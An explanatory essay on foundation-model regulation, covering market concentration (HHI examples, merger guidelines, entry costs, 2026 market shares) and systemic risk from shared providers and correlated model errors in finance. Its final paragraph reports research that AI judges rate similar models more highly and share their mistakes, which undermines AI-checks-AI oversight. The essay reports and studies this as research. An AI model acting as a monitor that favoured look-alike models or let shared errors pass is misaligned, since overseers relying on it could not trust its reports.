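# Limiting market concentration and managing systemic risk in the regulation of foundation models

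## What market concentration and systemic risk mean for foundation models

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many uses, from drafting contracts to writing software. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are applications that run on such models. A handful of companies supply the most capable models. Governments want to keep this market open to rivals, so that a few companies do not dictate the prices and terms on which everyone else uses AI, and they also want to prevent the models from causing harm on a large scale. Competition authorities work to keep the market open, mostly under laws far older than AI, while newer laws, such as the European Union's AI Act, cover safety. Efforts to achieve either aim can hinder the other.

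### The model and its supply chain

*Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) distinguishes two steps in making a foundation model usable, pre-training and fine-tuning, because their costs differ so much. In pre-training, the developer creates the foundation model by training it on an enormous quantity of text, images or other data, using specialised chips. In fine-tuning, the developer or a customer trains that model a little further on a smaller set of examples from one line of work. A hospital group with years of treatment records can fine-tune a model on them for far less than pre-training would cost. A great many companies can therefore adapt a leading model, although few can pre-train one.

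A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the highest capability reached at the time, so last year's frontier model may not be one now. The EU AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" where most researchers say "foundation model". Under the Act's definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, such a model must have "significant generality" and be competent at a wide range of distinct tasks. A provider is the company that develops a model and puts it on the market, even if it gives the model away.

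*Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, divides the AI supply chain into five layers. The bottom layer is the chips that do the arithmetic. The second is data centres and cloud services, which rent out computing power so that developers need not own the machines. The third is training data and the tools for handling it. The fourth is the foundation model, and the fifth is the application that a user opens. A small firm selling a note-taking app to doctors may never deal with a chip maker, yet every note the app produces depends on all the layers underneath.

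The number of sellers varies widely between layers. *Unpacking the AI supply chain* (Gambacorta and Shreeti, 2025) puts Nvidia's share of the specialised-chip market above 90 percent, and the combined share of the three biggest cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) at nearly three-quarters. It counts more than 300 foundation models but only a handful of firms that make them, so the number of models is a poor guide to the number of competitors.

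Several companies also work at more than one layer. Alphabet, Google's parent, designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and sells applications. A start-up that wants to sell a model may therefore have to rent computing power from a company that sells a rival one. OpenAI and Anthropic build frontier models but sell little computing or cloud capacity to outsiders. According to Frost and colleagues, they have been building up their own capacity through partnerships and investment deals.

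### Concentration and contestability

Market concentration is the degree to which a few providers hold most of the supply. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. Take each company's market share in percent, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 10,000 (100²), while a market of a hundred equal-sized companies scores 100. Squaring the market shares gives large companies disproportionate weight. One company with 40 percent of the market adds 1,600 points, while four companies with 10 percent each add 400 in total.

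If four providers hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the two smallest merge, the new company holds 30 percent and the index rises to 1,600 + 900 + 900 = 3,400. A merger of companies with shares a and b always raises the index by 2ab, because (a + b)² is larger than a² + b² by that amount. Here the increase is 2 × 20 × 10 = 400.

Both totals are well above 1,800 points, the threshold for a highly concentrated market under *Guideline 1* of the merger guidelines that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued together in 2023. The four-provider market is therefore highly concentrated even before the merger. When a merger leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100, the agencies presume that it will substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly, though the companies can try to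 rebut this. This merger triggers the presumption because it raises the index by 400 points. It does not meet an alternative test, which requires the merged company to hold more than 30 percent of the market, because this one holds exactly 30.

The agencies' previous guidelines, from 2010, were more lenient. Their thresholds were an index above 2,500 and a rise of more than 200 (Congressional Research Service, 2024), and the example exceeds those too. After the change of administration, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, announced in February 2025 that the 2023 version remained in effect. Brown (2026), in *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*, reported that an FTC lawyer said the guidelines were helping the agency assess mergers in AI.

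The index can be calculated only after someone has defined the market, which is hard to do for foundation models. It is not obvious, for example, whether a model that anyone can download and run should count as a competitor of one that a company sells by subscription. If it should, the same four providers might hold 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of this wider market, while fifty small ones hold 1 percent each. The index would then be 800. The same merger would raise it by 100, to 900, and trigger no presumption, so the merging companies would probably argue for the wider market.

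The presumption also applies only to mergers. If a provider grows to a 40 percent market share because customers prefer its model, the index rises just as much, but the guideline does not apply.

Contestability is how easily a new company could enter a market and take customers from the companies already there, whatever their number. Even a market with two providers can be contestable if a newcomer could rent the chips, hire the engineers and win over customers who are able to switch in an afternoon. Six providers can still make up a closed market if exclusive contracts tie up the computing power, or if customers have built their products so tightly around one model that switching would mean rebuilding them. Vipra and Korinek want regulators to protect contestability rather than pick a number of companies, given that high training costs already push the market towards few providers. That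 seems sensible, but no simple index measures contestability, which may be part of why merger control relies so heavily on market shares.

### Two senses of "systemic risk"

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it means the risk that one failure spreads because many parties depend on the same thing or on each other. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, connect one of its most cited definitions to the bank runs of the 1930s, when local bank failures set off others across the whole system.

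Foundation models can create this kind of risk outside finance as well. Suppose lenders, recruiters and social media companies all build on one leading model, and a new version is biased against some group of people. That group would have more loans refused, job applications rejected and posts deleted, all at the same time, and people inside any one company would have little reason to notice the pattern. This could happen even if the model were not especially capable, as long as it was widely used.

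The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a different sense. Under Article 3(65), a risk is systemic if it is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", has a "significant impact on the Union market" and can be "propagated at scale across the value chain". Capabilities are high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The impact on the market can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Later amendments to Article 3 did not change this definition. Providers of models with systemic risk have extra duties under the Act.

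An example of systemic risk in the legal sense would be a frontier model that can guide a person with little training through making a biological weapon, where earlier models gave much less help. The Code of Practice, a set of guidelines from July 2025 that providers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, lists four specified systemic risks: weapons of this kind, loss of control over a model, offensive hacking and harmful manipulation.

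A model can pose a systemic risk in one sense but not the other. An old, mediocre model inside thousands of products would worry a bank supervisor. It would probably not pose a systemic risk under the Act, because on the reading that Hacker and colleagues think prevails, a risk does not qualify if less advanced models pose it to roughly the same degree. A new frontier model with a few hundred users could be the reverse case. The legal definition, in Article 3(65), comes closest to the financial one with the word "reach", but it still requires the risk to stem from advanced capabilities.

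Hacker and colleagues call it a conceptual error to tie systemic risk to the most advanced models. They argue that research on finance has long placed systemic risk in the connections between parts, and that a less advanced model can also do severe harm at scale. Their objection to the term is persuasive, but it is less clear that the term does much harm to the law. Legislators can reasonably want a term for dangers that grow with capability, and Hacker and colleagues accept that the Act's heavier duties might apply only to some models, for instance to spare small companies. They want the Act to present that limit as a policy choice, without implying that other models are free of systemic risk.

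### Where the two aims meet

The goals of keeping the market open and preventing large-scale harm affect each other in at least four ways. Compliance costs, competitive pressure and the law on agreements between rivals can each bring the two goals into conflict. Dependence on a few suppliers is the exception, because more competition there should also reduce risk.

Safety duties cost money, and much of the cost is fixed, so it stays about the same however many customers a company has. If mandatory tests cost $20 million a year, a provider with $1 billion in revenue spends 2 percent of it on them, while a newcomer with $50 million spends 40 percent. Vipra and Korinek warn that such burdens can entrench large companies, which may lobby for them for that reason. Economists call it regulatory capture when regulated companies shape rules to their own advantage. *Market Incentives for AI Safety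 Investment* (2026) uses a theoretical model of the supply chain to show that strict rules could even drive out a provider already in the market. How much safety rules conflict with competition depends on how large these costs are compared with the other costs of entry. A company that must spend a billion dollars on training to compete at the frontier is unlikely to be deterred by another $20 million for tests, but a small company with a cheaper model might be.

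Competition between developers can cut safety work short. Two developers might each have a new model ready and want three more months to test it. If only one waits, it loses customers to the other, so both release now, even though each would prefer that both wait. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes this danger as a race to the bottom. It gives a safety regulator a reason to want fewer rivals, which conflicts with a competition authority's aim of preserving competition.

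Vipra and Korinek note that market concentration could also increase risk, because a company with monopoly profits could afford to build more powerful, and so more dangerous, models sooner. Competition among the businesses that buy access to a model may also affect safety differently from competition among developers. In the theoretical model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, competing buyers generally invest more in safety than would be best for the industry's joint profit. The strength of the conflict between competition and safety, and perhaps even its existence, depends on who is competing and over what.

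Limiting market concentration also reduces systemic risk when that risk comes from dependence on a few suppliers. Each business sensibly picks the best available model, but as a result most rely on the same one or two. According to *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a single firm cannot see this shared dependence from its own position or remove it with its own controls. If one provider serves every hospital in a country, an outage cuts them all off, whereas with four providers of equal size, an outage at one cuts off a quarter of them. Having four providers helps less if their models have similar training data and so make the same mistakes.

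Competition can lower systemic risk in the financial sense, but not in the sense used in the Act. Splitting the supply among more companies does not make a model less useful to someone building a weapon, and it may make that capability more widely available.

Developers caught in a race could try to agree to slow down or to withhold a dangerous model, but one of the main purposes of competition law is to stop rivals from agreeing to restrict supply. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the central US antitrust statute, outlaws agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would treat a contract to pause development as an output restriction, which courts ordinarily condemn without weighing its benefits. Joint testing and sharing information about accidents are easier to defend, as long as the companies do not exchange commercially sensitive details. Felstead argues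 that the mere possibility of a lawsuit may still deter developers from cooperation that the law would allow. A pause required by law or regulation would not violate antitrust law, so a government that wants one could remove the obstacle by ordering it.

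## How many companies the foundation-model market can hold

In September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead, Vipra and Korinek forecast that the market for the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly, meaning that one company could supply it more cheaply than several could. This usually happens when each extra company has to repeat the same large investment. Local water supply is the usual example, because a second network of pipes would be expensive and would not supply any more water. If foundation models work the same way, a government cannot create a market of ten strong competitors just by blocking mergers and punishing bad behaviour. The two economists changed their forecast considerably a year later.

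### The reasons for the forecast

Vipra and Korinek argue that the market tends toward concentration, mainly because training a model costs a lot and running it costs little. They cite an estimate of more than $100 million for training GPT-4. A provider would have to recover one cent per question if it answered ten billion questions with such a model, but a dollar per question if it answered a hundred million. A newcomer must therefore win many customers quickly or charge more than the leader. A single producer would be most efficient on cost alone, but it would also have great power over its customers.

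Providers also save money by serving many industries with one model, an advantage economists call economies of scope. The same model can plan a holiday and look for errors in computer code, so a company that sells both services pays for pre-training once. Providers can also improve the next version by training it on customers' conversations. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek considered this data feedback minor compared with the savings from scale.

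Newcomers also need chips and skilled engineers, and both are scarce. Microsoft reportedly spent $1.2 billion on a supercomputer for OpenAI's models, and many of the engineers who can train a frontier model already work for the leading companies. The shortage is much milder just behind the frontier, where older chips and less specialised engineers are enough. Vipra and Korinek therefore expected a handful of companies at the frontier and intense competition behind it, so their forecast of a natural monopoly applies only to the frontier.

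Vertical integration, in which one company works at several layers of the supply chain, could make entry even harder. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI gave it the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and Google became Anthropic's preferred supplier. Competition authorities later opened inquiries into these partnerships. At the other end of the chain, Microsoft was charging $30 per user per month for an AI assistant in its office software, and Google planned to charge business users the same. Vipra and Korinek saw this as a possible sign of a coming duopoly. They also acknowledged that a market this large might support more than one company despite the pull towards monopoly.

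They recommend that competition authorities keep the frontier contestable by examining mergers, exclusive contracts and below-cost pricing, with break-ups as a last resort. They also recommend that other regulators treat the leading providers somewhat like public utilities, because customers without alternatives cannot punish a provider for a bad product by leaving. These regulators would ensure that prices are reasonable, that nobody is denied access, and that models meet safety and reliability standards, perhaps as a condition of a licence.

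The advice is meant to serve both aims, with competition policy to let rivals in and standards to limit harm. The cost of meeting the standards could keep those rivals out, depending on the other costs of entry.

### How many companies can break even

Suppose that one generation of models brings in $20 billion of gross profit across the whole market, meaning revenue minus the cost of running the models, before anyone has paid for training. Each company that wants a share must first spend $4 billion on training. If n companies split the market equally, each earns $20 billion divided by n, and each breaks even as long as

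20 / n ≥ 4, so n ≤ 5.

At most five equal companies can recover their costs. If a sixth enters, each earns a gross profit of $3.33 billion, about $670 million less than the cost of entry. These figures are invented, but in general the number of equal companies a market can hold is at most its total gross profit divided by the cost of entry.

Safety tests that cost every provider $20 million would raise a frontier company's cost of entry from $4 billion to $4.02 billion, or by half a percent. The fifth company would then make a small loss, because $20 billion of gross profit divided by $4.02 billion is 4.98. This happens only because the example started exactly at the break-even point, and a market with $20.1 billion of gross profit would hold five companies again.

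For a follower that trains a smaller model for $20 million, the same tests double the cost of entry. If the followers' part of the market yields $200 million of gross profit, it can hold ten equal companies without the tests and five with them. A flat compliance cost that would barely affect frontier companies can therefore halve the number of followers. Vipra and Korinek propose utility-style rules mainly for providers of the most advanced models, where safety standards do the least damage to competition. The two parts of their advice are compatible as long as the expensive duties apply only to those providers.

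The arithmetic holds only if total gross profit stays the same however many companies share it, which price competition makes unlikely. A monopolist might earn the full $20 billion, while five companies undercutting each other might earn $10 billion between them, or $2 billion each, which is half of what each spent on training. In the extreme case, which economists call Bertrand competition, sellers of identical products cut prices until they only cover the cost of supplying one more unit. Gross profit is then zero and no company recovers its training costs, even though competition can stay intense for a while.

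### Fierce competition, with a risk of tipping

In a later version, from April 2024, the economists Vipra and Korinek described a market with two tiers. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored 90.1 and 90.0 on MMLU, a test of knowledge and problem-solving in 57 tasks. Mistral's model came next, at 81.2. The two leaders charged barely enough to cover the cost of running their models.

The gap had closed by November, when Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) counted 16 laboratories with models better than the original GPT-4, based on a public ranking in which people compare two models' answers to the same request. OpenAI's best model ranked first, but it would beat Anthropic's, which ranked fourth, only 57.7 percent of the time. OpenAI had also cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92 percent in less than 20 months. Korinek and Vipra wrote that if competition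 stayed this fierce, there would be little reason to worry about concentration.

Korinek and Vipra doubted that competition among foundation-model companies would last. In the early 2000s, many digital platform markets went through years of new entrants and heavy losses, until the losses became unsustainable and one or a few survivors collected monopoly profits. Economists call this tipping. Korinek and Vipra found some of the forces behind it in foundation models. Economies of scale and scope are as large as for platforms, and customers who are used to one product are slow to leave it. Network effects are much weaker, since a ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else joins.

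They found data feedback harder to judge. They cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that learning from customers' data can even favour companies that lag behind, if each additional batch of data helps less than the last. In that case, the follower learns more from a small amount of new data than the leader does.

The revision also added a cause of concentration that platforms did not have. Programmers at AI companies use the companies' own models, so the laboratory with the best internal model can build the next one faster. If that advantage grows with each round, competitors eventually cannot catch up. Korinek and Vipra say this happens only if further progress does not become harder too quickly.

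By the entry arithmetic, rising training costs reduce the number of companies the market can hold only if the cost of entry grows faster than gross profit. If the cost of entry triples with each generation, from $4 billion to $12 billion to $36 billion, while gross profit only doubles, from $20 billion to $40 billion to $80 billion, the market can hold five companies, then three, then two. If gross profit also triples, the market can still hold five. Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear which would rise faster. That uncertainty makes the revised forecast hard to refute, because it fits a market with many companies or with few, but the forecast does identify entry cost and gross profit as the quantities to watch.

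Their recommendations changed with their diagnosis. They still include rules that stop providers from refusing customers or charging them unfairly, but most of the new remedies are meant to keep the market from tipping: access to training data, common technical standards so that business customers can switch models, and disclosure of how the leading models are built. *Neural Network Effects*, a summary for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, adds publicly funded computing for smaller companies and universities.

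### The frontier in 2026

Recent surveys of business customers show that most of the money goes to a few companies, but they differ on which company leads. The investment firm Menlo Ventures (2026), in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, measured business spending on direct access to models through an API, the interface that lets a company's software send requests to a model. Anthropic received 55 percent of that spending, up from 40 percent a year before. OpenAI's share rose from 27 percent to 31, and Google's fell from 21 percent to 9.

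Those three shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067, more than twice the threshold for a highly concentrated market in the US merger guidelines. The same three companies contributed 2,770 points the year before. Whatever the remaining providers add, the index rose by more than 1,100 points in a year without any merger between the leaders.

Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic. The rival firm a16z, which has a stake in OpenAI, found OpenAI ahead. Its earlier survey, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, put OpenAI's share of large companies' spending on AI models at about 56 percent. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports that the survey covered 100 executives from companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and describes the result as an oligopoly, a market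 with a few dominant sellers. The two surveys cover different dates and kinds of spending, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. But each investor's figures put its own company first, so neither is a safe basis for ranking the companies. The evidence of concentration is more reliable, because a 56 percent share alone adds 3,136 points to the index.

Counting customers instead of money gives a more even picture. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reported on 162 businesses that had named a main platform for building AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Of these businesses, 33 percent named OpenAI, 24 percent Google and 11 percent Anthropic. Google, which looks nearly irrelevant in Menlo's figures, comes second here. Together, the three shares contribute just under 1,800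 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| API spending, 2026 (Menlo Ventures) | 31% | 55% | 9% |
| Large companies' spending on models, earlier survey (a16z) | about 56% | not given | not given |
| Main agent platform, August 2026 (Marshall) | 33% | 11% | 24% |

The cost of staying at the frontier has risen about as steeply as the forecast assumed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the research group's recent findings, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending has been growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic's total covers all its computing, including answers to paying customers, so training a single model costs less. Estimates for single models are also uncertain.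 The April 2024 version of the forecast cited $630 million for Google's Gemini, about three-quarters of it for computing, while the November version cited $130 million for the computing.

Revenue has grown faster than these costs. Menlo Ventures estimates that businesses' spending on using AI rose 5.4-fold in a year, from $33 billion to $177 billion. By the entry arithmetic, a market that grows that much while the cost of competing grows three- or fourfold should have room for more companies. Instead, the two leaders' share of API spending rose from 67 to 86 percent, which rising fixed costs alone do not explain. Menlo's explanation is that customers spend their money on the more capable models. It seems right to me that a small lead in quality can attract most of the demand when the best model finishes a job that the second-best only partly completes.

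The market can hold fewer companies when their shares are unequal. If companies split the $20 billion from the earlier example in Menlo's proportions, Anthropic gets $11 billion, OpenAI $6.2 billion and Google $1.8 billion. With a $4 billion cost of entry, the market then supports two companies instead of five equal ones. Google can still stay in because it also uses its models in its own products, such as search, email and office software. Vipra and Korinek listed such economies of scope as a reason to expect concentration, but here they keep a third competitor in the market.

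Even the leading companies may have little money to spare. Menlo Ventures counts $1.70 of revenue from the use of AI for every dollar spent on developing models in 2026, and says that the frontier laboratories receive 69 percent of that revenue, or about $1.17. After development, that leaves 17 cents, plus whatever consumers pay, to cover the cost of running the models. Investors can accept this while revenue multiplies every year, but if growth slowed, the market might well enter the kind of shake-out Korinek and Vipra described.

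No single company has won the foundation-model market so far. In the commentator's newsletter *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, Parekh (2026) describes the frontier as a two-horse race, with annualised revenue of $81 billion for Anthropic and about $70 billion for OpenAI, and equally capable models. If better internal models do help a laboratory pull away, they have not yet put either company clearly ahead of the other, though they may have helped both pull away from the rest.

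### Behind the frontier

The second half of the 2023 forecast, intense competition among less capable models, has proved more accurate than the first. Much of that competition comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. According to Menlo Ventures, which calls them open-source, their share of businesses' usage rose from 11 to 19 percent in a year, while their share of spending stayed at 4 percent. If both figures cover the same market, using an open-weight model costs less than a fifth as much per unit as using a closed one. Customers benefit because they pay for the computing and little or nothing for the model, but the developer is left with little gross profit to fund its next model.

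Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less on several measures. Larger open models, which need hardware that few people have at home, presumably trail by less. A provider that stopped improving its model would soon be competing with open models that are nearly free. A company considering entry would therefore have perhaps a year to earn back what it spent on each generation of its model.

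Prices follow a similar pattern. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of OpenAI's o3, which in January 2025 could score 75 percent on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

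Earlier estimates varied widely with the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found declines of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, and a second that found declines of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another. The rate is therefore uncertain, but these estimates all show a decline.

Falling prices do not prove that the market is open, because Roodman measured the cost of using a model, and a newcomer to the frontier has to pay to train one. Leading companies also benefit from the savings, and in the example OpenAI undercut itself. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, concludes that open models threaten the leaders less than they seem to, because frontier companies also keep getting cheaper at any given level of performance. A follower has to offer last year's capability at this year's price, which the leader may already be doing.

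### Whether rivalry will keep the market open

Thibault Schrepel and Alex Pentland, in *Competition Between AI Foundation Models* (2023), were more impressed by the competition between models, which they described as strong and dynamic at the time, though they also wanted legal institutions to keep a handful of companies from freezing the market. A senior engineer at Google went further in a memo that leaked in May 2023, claiming that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", a lasting advantage that protects a company from competitors. The engineer's evidence included small models that had been trained on the outputs of large ones and seemed to perform almost as well. Vipra and Korinek replied that later research had found that these imitations handled general questions well but lacked the breadth of the originals.

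The optimists have better evidence now than they had then. At the end of 2023, according to Korinek and Vipra, ChatGPT and Microsoft's products, both running on OpenAI's models, took 69 percent of spending on generative AI, and Anthropic was too small to be listed separately. Three years later, Anthropic has higher revenue than OpenAI, and even the survey by OpenAI's investor showed OpenAI's share shrinking. But Chang (2026), in *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum*, reported in August that payment data from more than 70,000 US companies showed OpenAI gaining ground again.

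Pricing also suggests that the leaders constrain each other. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* describes Anthropic as taking a hard line on discounts once customers have used up the tokens, or units of text, that they bought. That gave OpenAI an opening to offer more flexible terms. The market in 2026 is therefore somewhere between Bertrand competition, in which Anthropic could not have taken a hard line, and monopoly, in which it would have had no rival to lose customers to.

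Low switching costs make this rivalry possible. Some businesses in Marshall's survey use both OpenAI's and Anthropic's agent tools, and a customer with accounts at two providers can move work between them without much trouble. A service called OpenRouter gives developers access to hundreds of models in one place, much like the aggregators that Korinek and Vipra recommended.

But contestability also requires that new companies can enter the market, and customers switching between OpenAI and Anthropic doesn't show this, because both companies were already there in 2023. The best example of entry is xAI, Elon Musk's laboratory, whose model reached the top three of the public ranking within 17 months of the company's founding. Korinek and Vipra took this as evidence of how contestable the frontier is for someone willing to spend enough. Few people can spend that much, and a good model has not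 been enough to win business customers. By Menlo's figures, xAI and all other providers outside the top three, open-weight models included, together receive at most 5 percent of API spending.

Switching may also become harder as businesses hand more work to agents. In Marshall's survey, 52 of the 75 businesses that had OpenAI's agent tools had made them their main platform, compared with 17 of the 45 that had Anthropic's. A company that only sends questions to a model can quickly switch to another, but one that has built agents on a provider's platform has to rebuild and retest them first. This gives the provider some protection even after a rival has produced a better model.

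## When many users depend on the same few models

Few banks could train a frontier model, so most buy from the same few providers. More competition among those providers should reduce systemic risk in the financial sense, but how much depends on whether competing models fail at different times and in different ways.

### How far finance depends on a few suppliers

The Financial Stability Board coordinates national financial authorities. Its 2024 press release, *FSB assesses the financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, lists dependence on outside suppliers among the ways AI could increase systemic risk, along with correlated markets, cyberattacks and faulty models. The Board thought existing rules addressed many of these risks, but perhaps not all.

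A year later, the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) looked more closely at generative AI. Building such a model costs so much that banks often have to use an outside model or go without. The risk to the financial system depends on how important the service is to each bank, how few companies sell it, how easily a bank could replace it, and how many large institutions rely on it. The Board found little evidence that regulators were studying in depth how easily banks could replace these services, although this largely determines how long an outage would disrupt a bank. Regulators mostly rely on surveys of banks and seldom survey the AI suppliers.

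The best figures come from the UK, where the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority have surveyed financial firms every two years. The Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports the 2024 results, and DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports the latest round, from October 2026.

| UK financial firms' answers | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
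|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems that come from third parties | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| Highly material AI systems that come from third parties | not given | 35% | 53% |
| Top three companies' share of model providers named | 18% | 44% | not given |
| Top three companies' share of cloud providers named | not given | 73% | 79% |

The second row matters most because it covers "highly material" systems, which firms themselves consider very important to their business. Outside companies now supply more than half of these systems. The regulators caution that the respondents and the scope changed between surveys, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The provider shares count how often firms named a company, so a bank that runs one small experiment on a model counts as much as a bank that runs its call centre on it.

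For now, a model outage would probably slow staff at most firms but stop few payments. Of the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions in 2026, 80 percent used AI agents, but only 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9 percent expected to let agents execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers within a year.

The Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 76 percent of the financial firms surveyed used OpenAI's models, 57 percent used Google's and 35 percent used Anthropic's. Since the first two figures add up to 133 percent, at least 33 percent of the firms used both OpenAI and Google. Using both gives a firm a backup only if it can move tasks from one model to the other. Otherwise, a bank that writes code with one model and answers customers with another depends on both.

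The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warns that if many lenders use a model with the same hidden flaw, they could all underestimate the same risk and lend too cheaply, as lenders collectively mispriced risk before the 2008 crisis. It adds that trading firms with similar models could buy the same assets and then all sell at once in a panic, and that an outage of a key model could leave many firms unable to serve customers. The Bank acknowledges that AI could instead make markets more stable, for instance if better risk management means fewer firms have to sell positions in a hurry.

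Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to these risks. The Bank disagreed, and Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank was running simulations, including some of herding by AI agents in financial markets. By November, the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) had concluded that AI was making the financial system more interconnected through common technologies and providers.

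### One hundred banks, one model or five

Suppose 100 banks all use one model, which has a 2 percent chance of a serious failure each year. About once every 50 years, all 100 banks would be in trouble at the same time, and in the other years none would be.

Now spread the banks evenly over five models, each with the same 2 percent chance of failure, and assume for the moment that the failures are independent. The chance that none of the five fails in a given year is 0.98⁵, or 90.4 percent, so the chance of at least one failure is

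1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6 percent.

Some banks are therefore in trouble about once in ten years instead of once in fifty. But a single failure now affects only 20 of them. For all 100 to suffer, all five models must fail in the same year, and the chance of that is

0.02⁵ = 0.0000000032,

or about once in 310 million years. Even a year in which at least three of the five fail, which would affect 60 banks or more, comes only about once in 13,000 years.

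In both arrangements, an average of 2 percent of the 100 banks, or two banks, are affected each year. Spreading the banks out changes only how many are affected at once. This is still a large benefit, because the damage grows faster than the number of banks affected. If 20 banks cannot process payments, the other 80 can take over some of the work, but if all 100 are down, no bank is left to do so.

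Under the same assumptions, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures this bunching directly. If p is each model's chance of failure, and sᵢ is the fraction of banks that use model i, the variance of the fraction of banks affected in a year is

p(1 − p)(s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²).

The sum in the second pair of brackets is the index, with shares written as fractions instead of percentages. Going from one model to five with equal shares cuts the index from 10,000 points to 2,000 and the variance by four-fifths. A merger authority would still call that market highly concentrated, since 2,000 is above the US threshold of 1,800. Most of the protection against a common failure comes from the first few competitors, well before the market would count as healthy under merger control.

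### What separate models have in common

The figure of 310 million years assumes that the models fail independently. Suppose instead that one-tenth of each model's failures come from a cause that affects all five, such as a fault at a cloud company they all use. Each model still has a 2 percent chance of failing in a given year, but the chance that all five fail together is about 0.2 percent, or once in 500 years. That is one-tenth as often as a single model fails, whereas with independent failures it would be about one six-millionth as often. If half the failures have a common cause, all five fail together about half as often as a single model fails. Adding a sixth or a twentieth model hardly helps in either case, because the common cause would affect the added models too.

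On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for business software were down or badly impaired for more than four hours. According to OpenAI, its engineers had installed new monitoring software across the company's computing clusters, which overloaded the systems that manage them. The engineers needed those same systems to remove the software, which made the fault hard to fix. Because the cause was internal to OpenAI, a bank that could switch to another provider's model would have had a way around the outage.

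A second model would have been less help on 18 November 2025, when a fault at Cloudflare, a company that routes and protects web traffic, disrupted both ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The two companies train their own models, but many of their users reached them through Cloudflare. In the UK survey, the top three providers accounted for a much larger share of the cloud providers named than of the model providers named, so a bank that adds a second model may well run it on the same cloud.

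Failures can also spread when customers switch providers. If one of five equal providers goes down, the other four need 25 percent more capacity to serve its customers as well as their own. Spare computing power is expensive, and providers have little reason to keep that much idle in case a competitor fails. When ChatGPT, Claude and the search service Perplexity all had outages on 4 June 2024, TechCrunch suggested that people leaving ChatGPT might have overloaded the other two, though nobody confirmed this.

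Wrong answers are harder to notice than outages, and there is stronger evidence that different models share them. Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time.

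Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. But larger and more accurate models, which banks are most likely to buy, made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

Such correlation weakens the common safeguard of having a second model check the first. Two models might each get 10 percent of 10,000 four-option questions wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 100 questions, and the check would miss about 33 of those errors because the models gave the same wrong answer. If they gave the same wrong answer on 60 percent of the 100 questions, the check would miss 60. The real number would probably be higher, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so both would be wrong on more than 100.

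Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two very accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers built a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy. They found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge gives higher scores to models that resemble it.

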